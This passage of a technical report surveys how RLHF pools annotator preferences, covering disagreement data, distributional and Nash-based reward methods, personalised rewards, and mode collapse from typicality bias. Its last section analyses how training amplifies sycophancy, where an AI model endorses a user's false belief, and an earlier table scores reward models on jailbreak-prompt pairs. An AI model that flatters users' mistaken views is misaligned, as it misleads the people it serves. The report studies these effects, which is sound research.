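How much the choice of pooling rule matters depends on how often annotators disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this in two datasets that developers use to train reward models. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. Annotators disagreed about which response was better on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. On 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

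The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs to find out why people disagreed. Length was the most common reason, in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. In one case, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and annotators had to choose between answers of 356 and 53 words. In other pairs, people disagreed over formatting, taste in creative writing, or what an unclear request meant. Errors in the responses played a part in only 14% and 24% of cases, respectively. The researchers assigned the reasons themselves, with moderate agreement, but most of these disputes look like differences in taste that another label would not settle.

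Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on these datasets from an 8-billion-parameter language model and measured how strongly each favoured one response over the other. On average, the models favoured one response about as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed, whether the training data contained only the majority's choice or every annotator's label. Two larger reward models from 2024 also did not rate disputed pairs as nearly equal.

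Majority labels explain part of this, since they hide the disagreement. The result for models trained on every label is more surprising, because the loss should push the fitted gap towards zero when annotators split evenly, and a single score per response can represent a near-tie. With roughly 10,000 training pairs, these models may not have learned which differences divide people. The measure also overstates how strongly they favour one response. It records the lead of whichever response the model scores higher, so random errors in the scores inflate the lead instead of cancelling out. Even on pairs that most annotators called a tie, the Bradley-Terry model trained on MultiPref's majority labels gave the response it scored higher a 66% chance of winning, compared with 79% on pairs where annotators agreed on a winner.

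Zhang and colleagues found similar behaviour in language models that act as judges, which consistently pick a winner when people disagree and mark down models for asking what an unclear request means. Replacing annotators with AI judges can therefore remove disagreement from the data even though people still disagree.

### Whose preferences enter the pool

Under all of these rules, the result also depends on who the annotators are. Suppose that 70% of the public would rank the three poems A, B, C and 30% would rank them B, C, A, while the developer's annotators split 60–40 as before. If a share $s$ of the pool ranks A first, A's Borda score is $s$ and B's is $1 - s/2$, so A leads only when $s$ is above two thirds. A reward model would therefore favour A if it were fitted to the whole public, but B if it were fitted to these annotators. A majority vote among all the annotators would have hidden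 this difference, because most of the public and most of the annotators rank A first.

A developer who knew the public's split could match it by weighting each label from A's supporters by 7/6 and each label from the others by 3/4. In practice, the developer knows people's age, income or country at best. Weighting by those traits helps only if the annotators from an under-represented group think like the rest of that group, and it can't help if nobody from the group took part.

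Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical company whose chatbot advises American students on applying to college. The company asks customers which responses they find helpful. Most customers come from well-off families and don't need information about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Most users get slightly better answers, but the poorest lose information they need to work out how to pay for college.

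Two separate faults could produce this result. The customers may not resemble the students the company wants to serve, in which case a better sample would help. But if 80% of those students really are well off, most labels from a representative sample would still favour leaving out the grant, because each label counts equally however much the answer matters to the person who gave it. If leaving out the grant benefits each well-off student by 1 unit and harms each poorer one by 10, then for every 100 students it does 80 units of good and 200 of harm.

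High agreement among annotators can't show that a pool is representative, since people with similar backgrounds may agree with one another and differ from everyone else. Zhang and colleagues' figures describe disagreement within two groups of annotators, not how the public would divide over the same responses. Measuring that would require giving a random sample of the population the same pairs and instructions, then comparing their answers with the annotators' labels and the reward model's scores. If the labels differ from the sample's answers, the problem is recruitment, but if the labels match and the scores don't, the problem is how the developer combined the labels.

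## Methods that keep disagreement in the learned objective

A reward model that gives each response a single score resolves every disagreement between annotators during training. Several newer methods preserve some of that disagreement. The example of ten annotators from the previous section shows how much the results of these methods differ. Six annotators rank the goldfish poems A, B, C, and four rank them B, C, A. A standard reward model gives B the highest score.

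### A spread of scores for each response

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but that the reward model can't see, such as who the annotator was or which instructions they had. Their method, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of scores. In one version, response $a$ has a mean $\mu_a$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_a$, and

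$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is the probability that a random draw from $a$'s range is higher than a separate draw from $b$'s. Another version spreads probability over a fixed grid of scores. In both versions the spread describes disagreement, so it doesn't necessarily shrink as the developer collects more labels.

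The researchers tested the method on an Anthropic dataset in which half the labels were for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, without indicating to the model which were which. They then scored pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each pair had one safe response and one harmful one.

| Reward model | Scored the harmful response higher | Accuracy on helpfulness labels |
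|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional (grid), mean score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional (grid), 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a range of scores for each response didn't help by itself, since the distributional model did worse than the standard one when judged by its mean scores. The improvement came from scoring each response near the bottom of its range. The experiment tested only how reward models score existing pairs of responses, not how a chatbot trained on those scores would behave.

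A developer could also use the spread to detect that a dataset combines conflicting aims, even if nobody had recorded them. In the normal version, differences between responses accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the labels were all about helpfulness and 77% when they were all about harmlessness, but only 53% when the dataset mixed the two.

For the poems, the winner depends on which part of each poem's range the developer uses. Everyone prefers B to C, so those two need narrow ranges, and only a very wide range for A can explain the 60–40 splits. Means of 2.53, 0.17 and −0.17 for A, B and C, with standard deviations of 10, 0.1 and 0.1, reproduce all three percentages to within about one point. A has the highest mean, but its 1st percentile is −20.7, so B wins under cautious scoring. This effectively gives a veto to the four people who rank A last, which makes sense when people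 object that a response is dangerous, but much less when they dislike couplets.

### A policy that no rival beats

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) trains towards the Nash equilibrium of a pairwise preference model, which an earlier section described. If $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that a random annotator prefers a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$, the equilibrium is the policy that does best against its toughest rival:

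$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

For a single prompt with a fixed list of responses and no penalty for moving away from the base policy, the voting rule called maximal lotteries gives the solution.

With the ten annotators, the lottery assigns probability 1 to A. If a policy writes A with probability $a$, a rival that always writes A beats it with probability $0.5a + 0.6(1-a)$, which is above one half unless $a = 1$. The rule is strictly majoritarian here, so the policy never writes B, even though four annotators prefer it. A 51–49 split in favor of A would have the same result.

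The lottery mixes responses when the majority's preferences form a cycle. Suppose a third of annotators rank the poems A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. A policy that writes the poems with probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$ has an average lead of $(c-b)/3$ over A, $(a-c)/3$ over B and $(b-a)/3$ over C. If no poem beats the policy, none of these leads is negative, so $c \ge b \ge a \ge c$ and each probability must be one third.

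Those thirds come from the balance of wins and match the group sizes only by coincidence. In the previous section's uneven cycle, with groups of four, three and three, the lottery gives A 40%, B 20% and C 40%, although C had the lowest Borda score.

In practice, developers add the usual penalty for moving away from the base policy. According to *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026), the game then has exactly one equilibrium. In this report's notation it satisfies

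$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\beta P(y \,\succ\, \pi^*)},$$

which is the tilt formula with a response's score replaced by its probability of beating the policy itself. If the base policy writes the three poems equally often, β = 10 gives A 64%, B 31% and C 5%, and β = 50 gives A about 99%. Below β ≈ 2.3, B is slightly ahead, because the policy still writes C often and B always beats C. So Nash learning follows the majority closely only when training is strong. Nobody can list every possible answer to a real prompt, so developers approximate the equilibrium by training the policy against versions of itself.

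The main argument for Nash learning is a guarantee about average benefit. Gölz and colleagues proved that, unlike RLHF, it achieves the best possible worst-case distortion for any base policy and any limit on how far training may move from that policy. But the guarantee covers only the average over the whole population, so a policy can satisfy it while serving some groups badly.

### Several rewards in place of one

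*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) learns a small set of weighted reward functions. The set is calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the functions that score one response higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it. For the ten annotators, a calibrated set could consist of one function with weight 0.6 that ranks the poems A, B, C and another with weight 0.4 that ranks them B, C, A.

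The developer trains a separate policy on each reward function, so whose preferences prevail depends on how they use the policies. A chatbot could show answers from all the policies, merge the answers into a consensus statement, use the policy closest to what a user asks for, or pick a policy at random according to the weights.

Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, even for one prompt with every percentage known. But an approximate set can be small, because the number of functions needed for an average squared error of ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε. The researchers build the set one function at a time, fitting each new function to the remaining errors. They tested this on four datasets, one of which used scores from models instead of human annotators. Two to four functions were enough to match the annotators' splits on new prompts better than any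 single ranking could.

A single ranking is fairly easy to beat, because it amounts to predicting 100–0 on every pair. A Bradley-Terry model can predict 60–40, but the comparison didn't include such predictions. The functions ranked new responses differently from one another, but the researchers used those rankings in place of training separate policies.

A perfectly calibrated set can also contain rankings that no annotator holds. Suppose annotators split evenly on all three pairs of poems. Half may rank the poems A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. Or half may rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. The percentages are the same in both cases, but everyone's second choice is B in the first and A in the second. A set split evenly between the first two rankings would therefore be perfectly calibrated even if the annotators held the other two.

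### What two comparisons per person reveal

The developer could distinguish these populations by asking each person to compare both A with B and B with C. If the rankings are A > B > C and C > B > A, everyone who picks A over B also picks B over C. If they are B > A > C and C > A > B, everyone who picks A over B picks C over B. This connection does not appear in the data if each person gives only one answer.

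Two answers also help to separate indifference from firm disagreement. Let $q$ be the probability that a given person chooses A over B. One comparison per person reveals only the average of $q$, which is 0.5 if everyone is indifferent and also if half the people always choose A and half always choose B. If each person answers twice, independently, the share who choose A both times is the average of $q^2$. That is 25% if everyone is indifferent and 50% if they are firmly divided. (An annotator who remembers the first answer and repeats it will look more certain than they are.)

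The survey by Halpern and colleagues describes two recent papers with formal results for rewards that are weighted sums of features. One comparison per annotator isn't enough to determine which response is better by an egalitarian standard, but under mild conditions two are enough to recover the whole distribution of annotator types. A developer could then optimize for the average benefit, a more equal distribution of benefits, or any other target. Asking people to pick the best of three responses, or recording how long they take to decide, can supply similar information.

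However, the training method has to use the connection between a person's answers. Gölz and colleagues found that their lower bound on distortion still applies to RLHF and Nash learning when each user supplies several comparisons. Both methods pool the comparisons, so they discard the information about which ones came from the same user.

### Personal rewards from shared parts

With a few more answers from the same person, a developer can fit a reward for that person alone. Training a separate network for each user would take far too much data. Low-rank reward modelling instead learns a few components $v_1, \dots, v_K$ that all users share, and fits only $K$ weights for user $n$:

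$$r_n(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{n,k}\,v_k(x,y).$$

Suppose one component scores regular rhyme and gives poems A, B and C scores of 2, 0 and 0, while another scores wit and gives them 0, 2 and 1. Weights of 1 and 0.5 produce the ranking A, B, C, and weights of 0.5 and 1.5 produce B, C, A. Real components aren't labelled this clearly. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) cites work in which ten comparisons were enough to estimate a new user's weights. The method can't represent a taste that no component captures, however many comparisons the user makes.

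Freedman assembles a jury from individual users' rewards, though an assistant could instead follow each user's own reward. A language model proposes several answers, each juror's reward ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. The choice of pooling rule therefore matters again. With our ten annotators as jurors, Borda picks B, while instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, picks A. Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting because near-copies of an answer don't change the result.

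The jury can also change over time, since adding a juror requires only new weights. Freedman tested the system with simulated annotators from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries and found that both the voting rule and the jury's membership could substantially change the outcome. Because the annotators were simulated, the test can't show whether the system would serve real users better.

### Proportional shares and guarantees for groups

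A population-proportional policy would give the ten annotators poem A 60% of the time and poem B 40% of the time. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) describes such a method by Kim and colleagues. The method represents groups with different favourites in proportion to their size and limits how much anyone gains by misreporting their preferences.

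Proportionality has a cost when the policy doesn't know who is asking. A random user then receives their favourite poem with probability

$$0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52,$$

compared with 0.6 if the policy always writes A. The minority gets something, but fewer people get what they want. If the policy knew which group each user belonged to, everyone could have their favourite.

Brodkey and colleagues (October 2026) use group membership in this way. The developer lists the groups in advance, and they may overlap, so one user can belong to the groups for young people, parents and coffee experts. The method keeps a mixture of responses for each group and updates these mixtures after each comparison. It answers a user with a weighted average of the mixtures for that user's groups. It needs one comparison per user. The number of users needed grows only logarithmically with the number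 of groups, but is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share of the population.

With enough data, the method guarantees for every listed group at once that no fixed mixture of responses is much more popular within the group than the trained model's output, and that the group's distortion is at most the $D(\eta)$ from the previous section. The distortion approaches 1 if nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite response and training is allowed to move the model far enough to reach it. If group membership is unrelated to people's tastes, no method can guarantee a distortion below $D(\eta)$.

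The researchers tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, and on ratings of six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" that Claude Haiku 4.5 gave while playing 16 personas. They turned the ratings into simulated comparisons for training and used other people's ratings to measure the benefit. These are the average distortions for whichever group fared worst:

| Policy | Coffees | Answers |
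|---|---|---|
| Groupwise method | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Same method, ignoring groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Untrained, all options equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

On the coffees, Nash learning raised the average benefit but left several groups worse off than an even mixture would have. The even mixture did nearly as well as the groupwise method, so the gain from training was modest. On the answers, the even mixture did badly, partly because two of the six were false. The researchers chose the coffee groups by judgement after seeing some of the data, and neither study trained a language model. The results are encouraging for short lists of options, but a chatbot has far more possible answers.

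### Errors, single conversations and the choice of groups

A user who wrongly believes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon may mark down every answer that corrects them. If one of the shared components tracks agreement with the user, a few such comparisons will make their personal reward favour the error. Halpern and colleagues warn in their survey that personalisation can narrow what people read and reinforce their existing beliefs.

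Halpern and colleagues keep their sets of reward functions small, partly to limit how far personalisation goes. Users choose among a few viewpoints, so an assistant can't adapt to every mistake that a single user makes, but a popular mistake could still get its own reward function. A developer could also personalise only tone and length and hold accuracy to a common standard. This seems better, as long as the developer can tell a preference for brevity from a wish to avoid bad news.

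Mixtures have a different problem because each person sees only one conversation. In the college-advice example, suppose 20% of students need to hear about the Pell Grant, and the system samples a policy that mentions it in 20% of conversations. Across thousands of conversations, the share that mention the grant matches the share of students who need it, but four out of five of those students don't hear about it. Halpern and colleagues recommend sampling mainly for creative work, where variety is valuable in itself. For advice, the system could present several views or ask about the student's circumstances. In this example, it could mention the grant every time, which would add one sentence that most students don't need.

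Developers must also decide which disagreements to preserve. If 10% of annotators prefer a confident falsehood to the correct answer, a perfectly calibrated set must give 10% of its weight to reward functions that score the falsehood higher. Halpern and colleagues show that a developer can remove reward functions that disagree with the population unusually often, with only a limited loss of calibration. But that rule removes unpopular views without testing whether they are mistaken. The groupwise guarantee similarly covers only the groups the developer lists, so if the list includes age and gender but not income, poorer students have no guarantee of their own.

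Using a single reward model doesn't avoid these decisions, and Freedman argues that an explicit vote at least lets people inspect and change the rule. That is an advantage for the voting step, but outsiders would find the jurors harder to check, because each one is a list of weights on components that may be impossible to interpret.

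## Typical answers: how a taste for the familiar is sharpened

Even when annotators agree about which responses are good, training can produce a model that gives almost everyone the same answer. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces three stories that a chatbot wrote from the opening words "Without a goodbye". All three continue "Elara vanished. Her side of the bed was cold". Researchers call this loss of variety mode collapse, because the outputs cluster around the mode, the most probable output.

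The labels may partly explain why a model's answers become narrower. Annotators tend to prefer familiar wording and content when quality is equal, a tendency called typicality bias. But strong training can narrow the answers even when the labels are unbiased, and so can the example answers that developers train on before they collect any preferences.

### Typical answers and popular answers

The typical response to a prompt is the one the base policy writes most often. It can differ from the majority's favourite, which is the one most annotators choose over the alternatives. Suppose a user wants a name for a goldfish, and the base policy suggests "Goldie" eight times as often as "Captain", but 70% of annotators prefer "Captain".

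If the labels record this accurately, the fitted gap is ln(70/30) ≈ 0.85 in favour of "Captain". With β = 1, the trained policy still produces "Goldie" 3.4 times as often as "Captain", because "Goldie" was so much more common before training. With β = 5, it produces "Captain" 8.6 times as often as "Goldie". Strong training therefore moves a policy away from the typical answer if annotators dislike it. Training of any strength makes answers more typical only if the labels favour typical answers.

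### Evidence that annotators favour familiar text

There are psychological reasons to expect this. People tend to like things more after repeated exposure, and they judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. They also think less critically about information that fits what they already believe. Zhang and colleagues model the combined effect on annotators as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x),$$

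where $r_{\text{true}}$ is how well the response does its task and α is the strength of the bias. The log probability stands in for familiarity, since a language model learns to predict text from an enormous amount of human writing.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more probable response tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate was α = 0.57 ± 0.07 with probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 ± 0.07 with probabilities from GLM 4.5 Base. A difference of one standard deviation in log probability raised by 42% to 47% the odds that the more probable response got the higher helpfulness rating.

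In four other datasets, base models assigned the preferred response a higher probability in about 52% to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. One of those datasets has labels from GPT-4, so the pattern isn't limited to human annotators. These percentages are weaker evidence, because the researchers couldn't match the pairs on correctness, and good answers may be more probable than bad ones.

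The HelpSteer test has a milder version of the same problem. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and a clear answer is probably both more predictable and more helpful. The fit to the matched pairs had no separate term for clarity or length, so the estimate of 0.57 may partly reflect the value of clarity.

A bias of this size could reverse the vote on the goldfish names. If each name is a single token (the word or part of a word that a language model writes at each step), "Goldie" gets a bonus of 0.57 × ln 8 ≈ 1.19, which outweighs the 0.85 lead that "Captain" has on merit. About 58% of annotators would then choose "Goldie". At β = 5, the trained policy would write "Goldie" 43 times as often as "Captain", although 70% of annotators would choose "Captain" without the familiarity bias.

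### How training sharpens the base policy

Putting the biased reward into the tilt formula gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r_{\text{true}}(x,y)\,+\,\alpha\beta\log\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)} \;=\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha\beta}\;e^{\beta r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}.$$

If two responses are equally good, the last factor is the same for both, so training raises the ratio of their probabilities to the power 1 + αβ. With α = 0.57 and β = 10, the power is 6.7. If one response was twice as likely as the other before training, it ends up $2^{6.7}$, or about 104, times as likely. Without the bias, it would have stayed twice as likely, however strong the training.

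This idealised illustration assumes that training reaches the exact optimum and that the pretrained models used to measure familiarity behave like the developer's base policy. A bigger problem is that Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log probability per token, whereas the derivation uses the log probability of the whole response. The two are equal for a one-token name but not for a story. If one 100-token story starts out twice as likely as another of the same length, their average log probabilities differ by only ln 2/100. The power is then 1 + 5.7/100 ≈ 1.06, and after training the first story is about 2.1 times as likely as the second.

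The bias can still have a large effect when one long text is more predictable than another throughout. In the HelpSteer pairs, a difference of one standard deviation in predictability multiplied the odds of the more predictable response being preferred by at least 1.42. At β = 10, this becomes a factor of $1.42^{10}$, or about 33, in that response's favour. The measured bias seems to explain bland prose better than recurring plots, because a rare plot may make a story much less probable in only a few places, which has little effect on the average over every word.

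### Collapse without biased labels

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li et al., 2024) shows that the range of answers can narrow even if the reward model captures everyone's preferences perfectly. Suppose 51% of annotators prefer answer A and 49% prefer B. A policy trained only to maximise expected reward will always write A, because A's score is slightly higher. The researchers call this loss of minority preferences "preference collapse".

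The usual KL penalty softens this. If the base policy writes A and B equally often, the trained policy's odds are $(51/49)^\beta$, so it writes A 60% of the time at β = 10 and 98% at β = 100. With a 60–40 split in preferences, it writes A 98% of the time at β = 10.

This process favours the popular answer, whereas typicality bias favours whatever the base policy already wrote most. A researcher could tell the two apart by finding prompts for which people prefer an unusual answer even when familiarity can't sway them, and checking which answer becomes more common after training. (Borda scores can also favour bland answers, but that happens earlier, when the developer pools the labels.)

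The penalty also passes on the base policy's imbalances, and Xiao and colleagues consider this its main fault. When they sampled pairs of responses to the same prompt from Llama-2-7B, the model usually assigned almost all of the pair's combined probability to one response. The reward model's preferences over the same pairs were much more even. The researchers suspect length partly explains Llama's imbalance, since each extra token lowers a response's probability.

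If so, these figures probably overstate how often minority opinions disappear. A long paragraph recommending tea may be a thousand times less probable than a short one recommending coffee, even if the model recommends tea as often as coffee when all wordings are counted.

To match the annotators' proportions, Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a bonus of $-\log\pi(y\mid x)$, which is larger for rarer responses. The optimum is then $\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto e^{r(x,y)}$, so a 51–49 split stays 51–49. But this formula gives every string some probability, and far more strings are nonsensical than sensible. In practice, the researchers therefore use the bonus only for responses that the base policy finds reasonably likely, and keep the KL penalty for the rest.

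On two small models, this reduced the mismatch between the policy and the reward model by 29% and 41%, but it didn't make the outputs more varied. In the Llama-2-7B run with the 29% reduction, entropy, a measure of variety, fell from 1.05 to 0.79, and the average response more than doubled in length.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes mode collapse to the goal of maximising expected reward, and argues that the KL penalty opposes the resulting pressure without removing it. Its remedy divides each reward by the current probability of the outcome, so an answer earns less as it becomes more common. The policy settles where probability is proportional to reward. This makes sense if a reward of 2 means twice as good as a reward of 1. It does not make sense for scores fitted to comparisons, because an arbitrary constant can be added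 to every score, and adding 100 would change a ratio of 2 to 1 into 102 to 101.

### Where models lose variety

Much of the loss can happen before any preference training. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which a pretrained model learns to imitate example answers. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems at each stage of Tulu 3, a family of models built on Llama 3.1 70B. Their score, which is higher when the poems differ more in meaning, fell from 45.4% for the pretrained model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, and then to 10.8% after preference training with DPO.

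Other models lose most of their variety at different points, some during supervised fine-tuning and others during DPO, according to earlier work reviewed in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026). One study the paper cites found that RLHF made summaries less varied but made no meaningful difference to instruction following.

In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) compared pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. They collected stories beginning "Once upon a time" and used a language model to label eight attributes of each, including genre, location and the main character's name. Larger pretrained models wrote more varied stories, but larger instruction-tuned models generally wrote less varied ones. When they fine-tuned their own models on example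 answers, using more examples reduced variety further. They think variety falls because the examples cover a narrower range of subjects than the pretraining data, and larger models fit the examples more closely.

Skobelev and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since more fine-tuning data brought variety closer to the human level. They measured the probability that two independent answers to the same question match. If people split 70–30 on a survey question, that probability is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. A model that splits 90–10 has a matching probability of 0.82, which is 1.41 times the human figure, so its answers are too uniform. A model that splits 50–50 has a matching probability of 0.50, or 0.86 times the human figure, so its answers are too varied.

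Before this fine-tuning, three of the four instruction-tuned models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 on survey questions. On programming tasks, where the researchers measured similarity instead of exact matches, the ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models varied their solutions more than human programmers do. Fine-tuning on human answers moved the ratios towards 1 from both sides. The researchers also trained thousands of small models on artificial languages and found that limited data can leave a model either too uniform or too varied.

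These findings are compatible if a fine-tuned model approaches the variety of its examples. Survey answers from thousands of people are varied, but a set of example answers for an assistant may not be. Skobelev and colleagues proved that a model that predicts its target well must have a matching probability close to the target's. This guarantee is little help against typicality bias, because if the labels favour familiar text, the optimum of preference training is itself too narrow, and more labels only bring the model closer to it.

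Language models now supply many labels, so a model that has learned to write predictably might also reward predictable writing in others. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tested this on two families of 7-billion-parameter models. After training, each family's stories were easier for a model from the other family to predict. Their surprisal per token was 7% to 9% lower for one family and 24% to 25% lower for the other. Almost all of the drop came from supervised fine-tuning.

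When the same models judged which of two stories was better, their preference for the more predictable one hardly grew. The best estimate is an increase of less than one percentage point, though the data can't rule out a shift of about 5 points for the pairs that differed most. The study used only ten prompts. Its judges were general models, not reward models fitted to human choices, so it doesn't test whether annotators have a typicality bias. It does show that a developer can't infer which stories a model will prefer as a judge from how it writes.

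### What prompts and training can recover

The simplest remedy changes only the prompt. With verbalized sampling, a user asks for five jokes, for example, with the probability of each. Zhang and colleagues argue that a collapsed model asked for one joke returns its most typical joke, but that the most typical reply to a request for a distribution is a varied list. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states this way, its stated probabilities were close to how often each state's name appears in a collection of pretraining text, while direct requests kept producing California and Texas.

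These are the average variety scores across the models they tested:

| Task | One answer at a time | Five in a list | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4% | 18.3% | 21.9% |
| Stories | 22.2% | 29.6% | 34.7% |
| Jokes | 30.0% | 58.8% | 62.5% |

With verbalized sampling, Tulu 3 after DPO kept about 67% of the pretrained model's variety, compared with 24% for direct requests. But the table shows that most of the gain comes from asking for several answers at once. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as, or worse than, a plain request for all possible answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers to simple questions, the original verbalized prompt reached 78% coverage and the plain list prompt 93%. The success of such prompts also can't show why a model's answers had narrowed, since asking for five different jokes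 should increase variety whatever the cause.

Raising the sampling temperature, which makes improbable tokens more likely, is less promising. In the idealised formula, a temperature of 6.7 applied to whole responses would exactly undo the sharpening, but it would also reduce the tilt towards true quality from 10 to about 1.5. In practice, temperature acts on one token at a time, and Nik Khah and Bahreini cite evidence that raising it is only weakly linked to novelty and more strongly to incoherence.

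Springer and colleagues change the training instead. During pretraining, they put a short description of the subject and content before each document, so the model learns to write a description first and then a text that fits it. During fine-tuning, the model learns to answer from a given description, but the developer excludes the descriptions from the loss, so the model keeps the range of subjects it learned in pretraining. In a model with 2.5 billion parameters, this closed about 85% of the gap in story variety between the fine-tuned and pretrained versions. In the models the researchers tested earlier, prompts that asked for several different stories had not closed that gap. The drawback is that developers have to add the descriptions before pretraining.

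Developers can also change the preference data or the reward. Song describes one method that keeps rare, high-quality responses when selecting training data, and another that rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness. But rewarding novelty requires a reliable judge. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether their judges could distinguish a story from the same words in random order. All of them passed when asked which text was better, but every trained judge failed when asked which was more creative, and one chose the scrambled version 87% of the time.

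### When familiar text is the better choice

Familiar text is often easier to understand. A patient reading how to take a medicine benefits from standard phrasing, and loses nothing if another patient reads the same sentences. Subtracting α log π_base from the reward would cancel the sharpening, but it would also remove whatever part of that term reflects clarity.

Nik Khah and Bahreini cite findings that the quality of generated text falls when its probability is very low or very high. Preferring the more probable text is therefore sensible when the alternative is garbled, but harder to defend when both texts are fluent. A single α can't separate these cases, because its term rewards every increase in log probability equally, whether the text is garbled or fluent.

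A developer could test whether annotators prefer familiar explanations because they are clearer. One group of readers would get a familiar version and another an unusual version with the same content, and both would answer questions about it. If readers of the familiar version answer better, annotators who prefer it are probably responding to clarity. If both groups understand equally well and annotators still rate the familiar version as more accurate, they are mistaking familiarity for accuracy.

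Stories are harder to classify, because a reader who likes conventional plots isn't making a mistake. A reader may enjoy one story about Elara's disappearance, but a competition judge who receives 300 of them will not. An annotator who compares two stories at a time can't report the repetition. Developers could instead show annotators two sets of five stories and ask which set they would rather choose from.

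## Agreeable, long and confident answers: errors of judgement in the reward

Readers who mistake familiar wording for accuracy may also mistake agreement, length or confidence for quality. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to confirm that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. One response agrees, and another politely explains that it isn't. If the reward model scores the agreeable response higher, the mistake could have come from the annotators or from the reward model.

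When a reward model favors agreement, annotators may have preferred agreement too, in which case the model learned their preference correctly. Or they may have preferred corrections when all else was equal, but the agreeable responses in the training data happened to be better written, and the model learned to reward the agreement instead of the writing. In the second case, the developer can correct the error by adding pairs of responses that differ only in whether they agree with the user.

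### When training makes a trait more common

Sycophancy means endorsing a user's stated or implied view even when it is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the exact condition under which training increases it. Let $g$ be 1 if a response endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. Under the tilt formula, the share of endorsements after training is

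$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[g\,e^{\beta r}\big]}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[e^{\beta r}\big].$$

Subtracting the share before training gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\big(g,\,e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z}.$$

Sycophancy grows when the covariance is positive, which happens exactly when the base policy's endorsements have a higher average $e^{\beta r}$ than its corrections. The formula also holds for other traits a developer can measure, such as length or the use of bullet points.

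Suppose 30% of the base policy's answers endorse the belief about the Great Wall. Every correction scores 0, every endorsement scores 0.5, and β = 4. The exponentiated rewards are then 1 and $e^2 \approx 7.39$, and their average is $Z = 0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 7.39 \approx 2.92$. For a trait that a response either has or lacks, the covariance is $p(1-p)$ times the difference between the two groups' averages, where $p$ is the trait's share before training. The increase is

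$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.7 \times (7.39 - 1)}{2.92} \approx 0.46,$$

so endorsements rise from 30% of answers to 76%.

If the base policy endorsed the belief only 1% of the time, the same gap would raise the share to 7%. Training has little to amplify when the base policy already gives the correct answer with high probability, whatever the user believes.

With the scores above, best-of-N selection returns a correction only if all N candidates are corrections. Drawing 4 candidates produces an endorsement $1 - 0.7^4 \approx 76\%$ of the time, and drawing 16 produces one 99.7% of the time. The size of the gap between the scores doesn't matter here, because selection depends only on which candidate scores highest.

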